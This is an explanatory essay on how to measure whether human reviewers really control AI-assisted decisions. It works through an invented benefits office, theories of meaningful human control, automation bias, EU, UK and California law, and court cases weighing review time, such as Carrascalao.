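# Measuring meaningful human control over AI-assisted decisions

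## What has to be measured, and why a person's presence is not enough

Meaningful human control is a person's real and informed power over the outcome of a decision, rather than just a formal role in the process. In an AI-assisted decision, a system supplies a score, recommendation or draft to a person, the reviewer, whose job is to decide or approve. University admissions, hiring and medical diagnosis are common examples. Many laws require a person to make or control such decisions.

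Suppose a reviewer in a benefits office opens a claim. The system recommends refusal, the reviewer clicks "approve", and a refusal letter goes out. The office's log records a name, a time and an approval. The entry would be the same whether the reviewer read the whole file and agreed, glanced at the summary, or clicked while talking to a colleague. So the click cannot show that the reviewer decided anything. Anyone who wants to know needs other evidence, such as how long the reviewer spent on the claim, how much other work was waiting, and what the reviewer does when a recommendation is wrong.

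An invented office with fixed figures makes the problem easier to handle.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Files | 24,000 a month |
| Reviewers | 12, each working 20 days a month |
| Files per reviewer | 100 a day |
| Time available for review | 6 hours a day, or 3.6 minutes a file |
| Length of a file | 1,500 words |
| Wrong recommendations | 5%, or 1,200 a month |
| Median review time | 40 seconds |
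| Overrides | 1%, or 240 a month |

Review time runs from when a case appears to a reviewer until the reviewer acts on it. An override occurs when the reviewer changes or rejects a recommendation. A real office could get most of these numbers from its own records, but not the share of wrong recommendations, because a wrong recommendation that a reviewer approves looks the same in the records as a right one.

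Reviewers who rejected every wrong recommendation and no right one would still approve 95% of what they saw, so the 99% approval rate does not by itself show that review is failing. The problem is that reviewers override only 240 recommendations a month, while 1,200 are wrong. Even if every override were correct, 960 wrong recommendations a month would become decisions.

### Origin of the term

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from *Killer Robots* (2013), in which Article 36, a British group concerned with weapons law, pressed the UK government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The government had already promised that weapons would stay under human control. Article 36 replied that some person would always set the parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this was plainly not enough. For each attack, it wanted the operator to have adequate information,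 including why a system had suggested a target. It also wanted a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the result. Clicking "approve" is a positive action, but it does not show that the operator had adequate information, and it provides accountability only by attaching a name to the decision.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control" and describes how civil society and some states took it up. It also records different readings of the phrase. On one reading, control is meaningful if a person has enough time to intervene, exercise judgement or override. On another, good design and reliable functioning can provide control without a person at each decision. This disagreement has continued as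 the term has spread beyond the weapons debate.

The campaign group Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction. Roff and Moyes made the same point in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates to a United Nations meeting in April 2016. One of their two starting premises is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The premise also fits the benefits office if "fire" is replaced with "approve". The stakes differ, and a claimant can usually appeal while the victim of an attack cannot, but an appeal moves the work of finding the error from the office to the claimant.

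*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) notes that the term had by then spread well beyond weapons. Researchers have begun to measure such control in civil settings. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) put participants in the role of a physician allocating scarce hospital beds in a simulated pandemic. In one arrangement an AI agent gave information and advice, in another the participant handed it some of the patients, and in a third it sorted all the patients on the participant's prior instructions. Participants felt more engaged, could exercise more control and complied better with ethical guidelines in the first two arrangements than in the third. The simulation greatly simplified real triage, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions for hospitals from it. It does show that measures of control can detect differences in how an organisation divides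 work between people and machines.

### Two conditions for the system as a whole

Article 36 had named a requirement without a theory behind it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, drawing on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their actions. They first reject presence as a test of control. A person "in the loop" may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more, or may have too little information to use that influence. Even a person whose actions make a difference may misjudge what the system can do.

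Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then propose two necessary conditions. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the case and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system can give right answers without meeting this condition. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail, but was found to be detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. In the benefits office, suppose that a hospital stay excuses a missed appointment. A system that tracks this reason changes its recommendation when the file contains a hospital letter, while one that only counts missed appointments does not, however often its recommendations are correct.

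The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders must answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this example meets both requirements, and the same could easily happen with a software supplier and a benefits reviewer.

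Neither condition requires the reviewer to be the person in control. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and its actions may trace back to someone who finished their work long before the claim arrived. An office with a well-built system and well-informed policy staff might therefore satisfy both conditions without any reviewers. This view of control is defensible, but it is of limited help to someone who has to find out whether the 12 people employed to make decisions are actually making them.

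### Four conditions for the reviewer

For that purpose, the more useful account is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and ask what has to be true of the individual. They start from the view that human oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if four conditions hold: some available action would avert it, the person knows about both the risk and the action, the person is able to carry the action out, and the person wants to.

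*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options" as causal power, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the person's input by default. An override button does not give a person causal power if a supervisor reverses every override.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would achieve. This knowledge need not be perfect.

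*Self-control* is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can take it away, as can a job monotonous enough to make a normal person's mind wander.

*Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role. A reviewer lacks them if he or she is unwilling to make the effort, or uses the override to disadvantage a group of applicants. Conflicting duties can also weaken them. For example, a reviewer who has to clear 100 files by evening has a reason to prefer the quick answer.

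Sterz and colleagues attach no measures to these conditions, but each has natural candidates, with the partial exception of the last.

| Condition | What it means in the benefits office | Measures that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can reject a recommendation, and the rejection stands | Override rate; a check on what becomes of overrides |
| Epistemic access | The reviewer knows enough about the file, the rules and the system to recognise a wrong recommendation | Review time against the length of the file; tests of understanding; detection rate |
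| Self-control | The reviewer can keep attention on the file and act on a judgement | Workload; detection rate at different hours of the shift |
| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants the right decision and not just an empty queue | Indirect signs only, such as incentives and patterns of behaviour |

The override rate is the share of recommendations reviewers change or reject, and the detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations they catch. Workload is the demand a task places on a reviewer relative to the reviewer's capacity. These measures do not correspond one-to-one with the conditions. A reviewer may miss an error because they don't know the rule, are tired or don't care, and the detection rate is the same in all three cases. Time pressure can reduce epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power too, if the chance to intervene passes before the person can act.

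Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, but they do not say how much is enough in a given setting. A minimum standard for the benefits office has to come from the law or from the harm that a wrong refusal does.

The first three conditions, on their account, are also the conditions of moral responsibility. It is therefore unfair to blame a reviewer who lacked the power, the knowledge or the self-control to stop a bad decision, even if the log names them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so, creating an illusion of control. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this position, the "moral crumple zone", which is named after the part of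 a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

### Automation bias

A reviewer who has power, time and knowledge may still not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which the output serves as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A reviewer with this bias follows the recommendation without weighing it against the file.

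The bias grows as the system improves. Someone who works with a reliable system is usually right to focus on other things. If nothing bad happens, this becomes a habit, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". In the benefits office, a reviewer who approves all 100 of the day's files unread will be right about 95 times. Nothing that day will show the reviewer that the other five were wrong. A claimant may appeal months later, perhaps to a different department, and the reviewer may never hear of it.

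Sterz and colleagues list automation bias as a threat to epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They also describe a related effect called anchoring. For example, a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that agree with it. An anchored reviewer may read every word of a file and still interpret it in the recommendation's favour. Laziness is therefore too simple an explanation for undue influence, and a long review time does not rule it out.

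The strength of automation bias in any one workplace has to be measured. The Straits Times column mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, while some 70% did not. Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as mixed. In some cases people caught a system's errors, and in others they trusted it too little and overrode accurate output. Rejecting a correct recommendation is a false override, which a test that counts only missed errors will not detect. Automation bias is therefore a good reason to test reviewers rather than assume they will defer to the system.

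### Three questions

Most of the confusion about whether a person "really" decided comes from treating three questions as one: whether the person could decide, whether they engaged with the case, and whether that engagement changed the outcome.

Whether the person *could* decide depends on arrangements such as their authority, time, information and training. An auditor can examine much of this before any files arrive. In the invented office, a reviewer has 3.6 minutes for 1,500 words. If nobody can do the job properly in that time, the conduct of individual reviewers hardly matters.

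Whether the person actually engaged has to be judged from their behaviour. The reviewers took a median of 40 seconds, far less than the 3.6 minutes available. Unlike the time budget, this median is evidence against the reviewers. Asking them is a weak substitute for observing them because, as Van den Bosch and colleagues point out, the control people feel they have can differ from the control they have.

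Whether engagement *changed the outcome* is the hardest of the three to formulate properly. Counting the 240 overrides, the obvious evidence, would miss a reviewer who studies a file, agrees with a sound recommendation and so decides the case without changing the outcome. It would also credit a reviewer who rejects one file in a hundred at random to look diligent, without deciding any case. Good results are not conclusive either. Van den Bosch and colleagues treat compliance with guidelines as only weak evidence of control, because a system may happen to follow them without any deliberate control by a person.

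An office has to measure what the reviewer would have done if the recommendation had been wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their tracking condition on the same kind of conditional, which they take from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. In an example they use, a television viewer sees a match point, switches off and believes that Federer has won Wimbledon. Federer has won, but rain had stopped play and the broadcast was a recording of the previous year's final. The viewer's belief is true but is not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. A reviewer who approves a correct recommendation without reading it is in a similar position, because they would have approved a wrong one too. As long as the recommendations are right, a log of ordinary cases cannot distinguish this reviewer from a careful one. To see the difference,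 the office needs to plant wrong recommendations whose right answers it already knows.

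## The legal requirements, turned into things that can be checked

Legislators seldom specify how to test a reviewer. They write that a decision must not be "solely" automated, or that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and leave regulators and courts to decide what those words require of a reviewer with 100 files to clear in a day. The main legal regimes overlap a good deal in what they require of the reviewer, but differ more in the consequences when a reviewer falls short, and those consequences affect the purpose of an audit.

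### A threshold and a duty

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit qualifies. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists three situations in which an organisation may still take a solely automated decision: a contract with the person makes it necessary, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must then have safeguards, such as the chance to ask for human intervention and to challenge the result.

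Article 22's special rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so they do not apply if a reviewer has taken a meaningful part in the decision. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) confirmed this in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), when it announced its guidance on the subject.

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and requires organisations that use these systems to assign suitable people to do so. Hiring reviewers does not exempt either group from the Act.

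Suppose the invented benefits office is in the EU, and an auditor finds that its 12 reviewers approve files without reading them. Under Article 22, this means the refusals count as solely automated decisions, and the office has been acting unlawfully unless legislation authorises it to refuse claims that way. Under the AI Act, the same finding shows that the office has breached one of its duties, but it doesn't change the system's legal category.

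A threshold also gives organisations a reason to describe their reviewers' work favourably. In the draft impact assessment for its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO points out that many organisations call their systems "decision support" because a person keeps some role. In a separate government survey of businesses that had adopted AI, 84% said they checked automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking, while 2% reported no oversight. These answers are self-reported, and the benefits office could truthfully say that a person checks every file.

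### What European regulators expect of the reviewer

Under the European data protection authorities' joint guidelines on Article 22, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The organisation's data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned, should also record how far people take part in the decision and at what stage. An audit can sensibly start with that document, because it contains the organisation's own description of human involvement, which the auditor can compare with the logs.

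A reviewer can have authority and competence without considering the data, so an office can fall short of the guidelines even if its staff are well trained and free to override the AI. A reviewer in the benefits office who opens only the summary of a 1,500-word file has not considered all the relevant data.

The guidelines do not go into much more detail. In March 2025, the Dutch authority tried to provide it in a consultation text, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) dates the final version to 23 July 2025. The consultation text contains several dozen questions about people, technology, process and governance, with a warning that it is not a checklist because the context determines which questions matter.

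The Dutch regulator expects reviewers to be able to add facts that the system lacks and correct those it has wrong, not only to see the data it used. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. In another, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary amount look like a sign of fraud. If reviewers are not free to judge which facts are relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated. But asking for more information can burden the person concerned, and data-protection law restricts the collection of unnecessary data.

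Competence requires knowledge of both the subject and the system. The regulator asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, and whether they know which factors it uses and how often it is wrong. Where one person cannot master both the subject and the system, as may happen in medicine, the regulator suggests a team. It also cites an Austrian administrative court ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt a system's results uncritically.

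Formal authority to change a decision is easy to verify, but staff may be unable or reluctant to use it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the hypothetical example of a manager who receives an automatic warning about an employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but has never been told how to change it. In Poland's public employment services, staff could correct the profiles that an algorithm assigned to jobseekers. Their handbook told them that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned that the ministry would check corrections and that staff would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm, but under these conditions that is weak evidence that the algorithm was right.

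Sometimes the people doing the checking lack even the formal power to change anything. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, describes how Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

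The Dutch regulator does not specify how long a review should take. It says that less time makes intervention less meaningful, but that there is "no ideal time unit" because the right amount depends on the context. A decision with minor consequences may need less time than one that stops someone's income. The regulator treats daily targets as a warning sign and suggests going through the process several times with reviewers, if necessary with artificial files, to estimate how long a decision takes them. The benefits office could do this in a week and use the result to judge its own review times without a statutory minimum. If careful reviewers need eight minutes a file in the trial, the available 3.6 minutes are too few.

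The consultation text also covers pressures on a reviewer's independence. A red risk score can suggest guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and an insurer may instruct its staff not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. To test whether reviewers can form their own view, the regulator suggests having them decide some cases before the algorithm gives any input and comparing the results. It also recommends tracking overrides and planting errors, but warns that staff who know they are being monitored may become less willing to challenge the algorithm.

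The legal weight of all this is unclear. Organisations that responded to the consultation wanted the status of the final document clarified, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. Digital Policy Alert summarises the final version as a set of requirements, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens presented it as practical help. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a notice from the Dutch government, also describes it as containing examples and questions. An office does not break the law by answering one of these questions poorly, but poor answers to most of them would make it hard to argue that its reviewers' role is more than a token gesture.

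### Two cases against Uber

Uber's treatment of its drivers has tested Article 22 twice in the Netherlands, where the company has its European headquarters.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber maintained that its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that the human involvement had not been shown to be much more than a purely symbolic act, and it treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions. The two courts' opposite conclusions about the same review process suggest that the word "solely" does little on its own to make clear how much human involvement is enough.

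In the second case, the Dutch authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000. The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights organisation passed to the French regulator. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (8 October 2026), the Dutch authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud or after poor customer reviews, and permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers whose reviews stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. The authority says the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling yet.

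The fine is large enough that lawyers will cite it often, but it does not show how much human involvement is enough. The authority punished decisions that it found to be *fully* automated, so it did not have to decide that question. A company whose employees look at each case for ten seconds cannot tell from the fine whether that is sufficient. The amount does not help either, since it also covers the failure to inform drivers.

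The 2023 judgment is more useful here because Uber claimed that people had taken part and the court had to assess that claim. The court found the process insufficient but did not describe one that would pass. Some other courts have counted minutes and caseloads, which is closer to measurement.

### When the decision comes before the reviewer

A reviewer may do everything the guidelines expect but only see the case after the decision has in effect been made. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA uses personal data to score how likely people are to repay a debt, and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

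The court held that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision, if the bank or other recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract, carry it out or end it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's final step counted as a decision, the agency could deny having decided anything, and the bank would usually be unable to explain the score to the applicant.

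After SCHUFA, a test should examine what determined the decision rather than who made the final click. A person at the bank may have signed the refusal, but the signature makes little difference if the score had already determined the outcome. The court set no percentage for "strongly", and the rate at which people agree with the scores would be a poor measure, since even perfect reviewers in the benefits office would agree with 95% of the recommendations. The test should instead check whether a different recommendation on the same file would have changed the decision.

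A tool meant to support decisions can end up making them. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a system that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the rating. It advises presuming that a decision is automated wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and building in oversight as if the system were running on its own. This is design advice, and the EDPS explicitly offers no legal interpretation, but it fits well with the reasoning in SCHUFA.

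The timing of the human assessment also matters. In October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised on systems that select people for a closer check, for instance by a tax office. It accepted that public bodies may select people automatically without specific legislation if they have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and the selection leads to a meaningful human assessment. In a letter to the Senate, the Dutch government spelled out the condition that any consequences for the person may begin only after that human intervention.

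This condition is unusually easy to test. The benefits office sends its refusal letters after the reviewer's click, so it appears to comply. But if its system also suspended payments as soon as it flagged a claim, the suspension would take effect before anyone reviewed the file. A reviewer who lifted it a week later would correct the decision, but the claimant would already have gone a week without the money.

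### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". European regulators had used that phrase to interpret the GDPR, and it is now part of UK law, but Parliament did not say how much involvement is meaningful.

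The consequences of failing the test have changed too. The old article prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects except under specific conditions. According to the ICO, the new regime generally allows them if the organisation puts safeguards in place, with further conditions for sensitive information such as health data. The safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the outcome. Many organisations now face fewer restrictions than in the EU if they admit that a decision is solely automated, which weakens the incentive to employ reviewers for show. The change may not help the benefits office much, since claims files often contain health data.

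Parliament passed similar rules for the police and other law-enforcement bodies at the same time, in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. Under these rules, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. In some cases, such as when the usual safeguards would prejudice a criminal investigation, a body can do without them if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This means the human review can come after the decision has taken effect. Ministers may also make regulations specifying that particular kinds of case do, or do not, involve a person meaningfully, and the UK GDPR contains a corresponding power. If the UK ever adopts a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, ministers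 are likely to use these powers to do it.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles for consultation on 31 March 2026. The draft is meant to clarify what makes a decision solely automated and what each safeguard involves. The ICO planned to revise its impact assessment after the consultation and publish it with the final guidance, so a test based on the draft's wording may need to change.

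Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the law to be more explicit. In a report of 14 September 2026, it said that merely having a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises the committee's argument as saying that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) also identifies information and independence as the two things a reviewer must have.

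Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the committee recommended the government use its powers under the UK GDPR to write this into law. The ICO had told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) says the government was expected to reply by 14 November 2026. The committee's statement is not binding, but it is valuable because it names independence, which European guidelines leave largely implicit. An anchored reviewer lacks independence even with full authority, good training and a complete file.

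### California

The California Privacy Protection Agency has written the most compact definition. Its regulations on automated decision-making took effect at the start of 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Human involvement requires a reviewer to meet three conditions:

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
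- review and analyse that output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

As in the GDPR, this is a threshold. The rules for automated decision-making apply only if a business uses the output to make a decision without such a reviewer. They cover businesses, not public benefits offices, but the definition is a good template for a test anywhere because a reviewer can fail each part separately.

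The second condition is the most demanding because the reviewer must have done the work of "review and analyse" on the case itself. Training records can support the claim that a reviewer knows how to interpret a score, and a job description can support the claim that they have authority. But to show that someone analysed a particular file, a business needs evidence from the review itself. The definition doesn't specify how long an analysis should take, but a business would find it difficult to explain how a median of 40 seconds for 1,500 words meets it.

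### The AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act divide responsibility for human oversight of a high-risk system between the provider (the company that supplies it) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for recruitment and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

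These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, so the delay is no reason for the benefits office to put off an audit.

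The Act's wording leaves a gap between what a system lets a reviewer do and what the reviewer does. A provider can show that the screen has an override button, a confidence score and a warning about automation bias, but the reviewer may still ignore the warning and never press the button. The deployer's duties cover part of this gap, but they too mostly concern whom the organisation appoints and how it equips them.

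A deployer may also be unable to equip its reviewers properly. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into guiding questions for recruitment software. They found that the Act offers limited operational guidance, and that the problem grows when a supplier builds its product on another company's general-purpose model. The supplier may not get the technical information it needs. This lack of transparency makes meaningful oversight harder for the employer, because recruiters cannot learn a system's typical mistakes if the supplier does not know them.

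Complying with the AI Act does not determine whether a decision is solely automated under the GDPR. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, human oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A small team that monitors the system's overall performance, and can correct or stop it, might do much of that without deciding any individual claim. Each refusal could still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

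### Good process or better decisions?

The laws described so far mostly concern the reviewer's position and conduct, whereas the EDPS's definitions of "meaningful" and "effective" oversight both depend on results. For the purposes of its paper, oversight is meaningful if it is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality. It is effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm.

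Suppose the benefits office's reviewers read every file with care, but only half of their 240 monthly overrides are correct. They would fix 120 of the 1,200 wrong recommendations and overturn 120 right ones, so the office would still make 1,200 wrong decisions, as many as without the reviewers. This oversight is not meaningful by the EDPS's definition, because it has not improved the quality of the decisions. It might well pass under the GDPR guidelines or California's definition, provided that the reviewers were competent, had authority and analysed the files.

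The process-based view is the better guide to the legal question, because Article 22 protects people from having their case decided without a person, not from a person deciding badly. An office that wants to know whether its reviewers are worth having also needs to ask the EDPS's question, and in practice it can collect evidence for both at once. Crick mentions a further reason to do so. In a 2022 review of 41 policies requiring human oversight, Green argued that such policies often assume abilities that people do not reliably have. An office can therefore meet every formal requirement and still be relying on its staff for something they cannot do.

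### Six elements to check

Most of the legal requirements fall under six elements: authority, competence, information, time, independence, and review before the decision takes effect. No regime explicitly requires all six. Authority and competence appear in nearly every regime, while time appears mainly in guidance, although the other elements depend on it. As Crick points out, a reviewer also needs the practical power to act on a judgement within the time available. One element cannot make up for the lack of another, since ample time is of little use to a reviewer who is not allowed to change the outcome.

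None of these regimes sets a minimum review time, a maximum caseload, a required override rate or a required detection rate. The AI Act does set two related figures. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Deployers must also keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. Those logs need not show when a reviewer opened a file, so an office that wants to measure review time should have its own software record it.

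An office therefore has to choose its own thresholds and be ready to defend them. It should write them down before collecting the data, because a threshold chosen afterwards will tend to be one the office passes.

| Element | What to check | Evidence | Does any regime set a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can change the outcome, and the change stands | Written powers; what happened to past overrides; any penalties or extra work for those who made them | No |
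| Competence | The reviewer could decide the case without the system and knows how the system tends to fail | Training records; tests on sample files; questions about the system's inputs and errors | No |
| Information | The reviewer sees all the relevant data and can add to it or correct it | The review screen; logs of which documents the reviewer opened; requests for further information | No |
| Time | The time available is enough for the file and for what is at stake | Trial runs with careful reviewers; review times against file length; daily targets | No; the Dutch regulator expressly declines to give one |
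| Independence | The reviewer forms a view that the recommendation has not simply shaped | Decisions made before seeing the recommendation; the order and design of the screen; targets and instructions | No general figure; the AI Act requires two people to verify a remote biometric match separately |
| Timing before effect | Nothing happens to the person until the reviewer has decided | Time of the reviewer's decision against the time of any letter, suspension or deactivation | No; the order of events is what counts |

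## How courts have used minutes and caseloads as evidence

Without a statutory minimum to apply, courts have had to decide whether a given number of minutes or seconds was enough. The cases concerned ministers and lawyers who signed documents that officials, assistants or software had prepared, and most did not involve AI. The judges faced much the same problem as an auditor in the benefits office, because they had a signature but the parties disagreed about how much consideration the signer had given the document.

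### Forty-three minutes for two visas

At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, an Australian court set aside the immigration minister's decisions to cancel the visas of two men, Mr Taulahi and Mr Carrascalao, and ordered their immediate release from detention. Both had lived in Australia since childhood and had criminal records and past links to motorcycle gangs. About four hours later, while they were still in detention, the minister cancelled their visas again. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether the minister had personally considered the merits of the two cases, as the law required. They asked whether he had engaged in an "active intellectual process".

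Officials' emails allowed the court to work out how much time he had.

| | Taulahi | Carrascalao |
|---|---|---|
| All material | about 330 pages | about 370 pages |
| Department's submission | 13 pages | 9 pages |
| Draft reasons for cancelling | 9 pages | 10 pages |
| Email reached the minister's office | 7:43 pm | 7:37 pm, with a revised version at 8:08 pm |
| Minister's decision | 8:18 pm | 8:25 pm |

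The judges assumed that the minister's staff needed at least five minutes to print and sort the papers. That left him at most 43 minutes for the two cases combined.

The court accepted that a minister may use accurate summaries written by officials, and it did not rely on the fact that 43 minutes for 700 pages is less than four seconds a page. At a minimum, the minister had to read the two submissions and the two sets of draft reasons, 41 pages in all, and judge whether he needed any of the attachments. In 43 minutes, he had about a minute a page. The judges held that this was too little time for the thinking the law required, although a quick reader might get through the pages at that speed.

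The court relied more on the nature of the decision than on reading speed. Cancellation would have serious consequences for the men and their families. Neither man had a right to be heard beforehand, and afterwards they could ask the minister to reconsider only on the question of character. The draft reasons, which the minister signed without alteration, repeatedly stated that he had "noted", "accepted" or "considered" a point. The court treated each of these statements as a claim about his state of mind, and thought that forming so many states of mind would take considerable time.

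The minister's lawyers also argued that he had decided quickly because he already knew the cases. He had cancelled the same visas in April and May that year. The judges agreed that this was relevant but gave it little weight, because seven or eight months had passed and he had given no evidence of what he remembered. The basis for the decisions had also changed, since he no longer relied on confidential information. There was also no sign that he had seen the papers earlier in the day. An official had instructed colleagues to show him only the final versions, and the court inferred that they had complied.

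He had also signed a statement that he had given "full consideration to all of the information before me". The court accepted that he may have believed this, but held that his belief was not conclusive if he had not had time to do what he described. A reviewer's click on "approve" deserves no more weight than that statement, and probably less, because a reviewer who clicks it does not even claim to have considered anything.

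The two men had to prove their case, and the judges said they would need clear evidence to find that a minister had failed to engage. Besides time, the court also considered that neither the minister nor his chief of staff testified. Under an Australian rule of evidence, such silence does not prove that the minister failed to consider the cases, but it lets a court draw an unfavourable inference more confidently. The court set aside both decisions but stressed that it had not assessed whether cancelling the visas was right. Donnelly (2018), in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*, criticises the judgment in two respects but accepts its central finding.

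The judges drew on an older case, Douglas, about a minister who had to consider public submissions before protecting an Aboriginal heritage site. Reading the submissions would have taken some days, and he had a few days at most. His adviser testified that the minister normally read everything. The trial judge thought the case was close to the borderline and adjourned so that the minister could give evidence, but he gave none. The appeal court upheld the finding that he had not considered the submissions, mainly because he had too little opportunity to read them.

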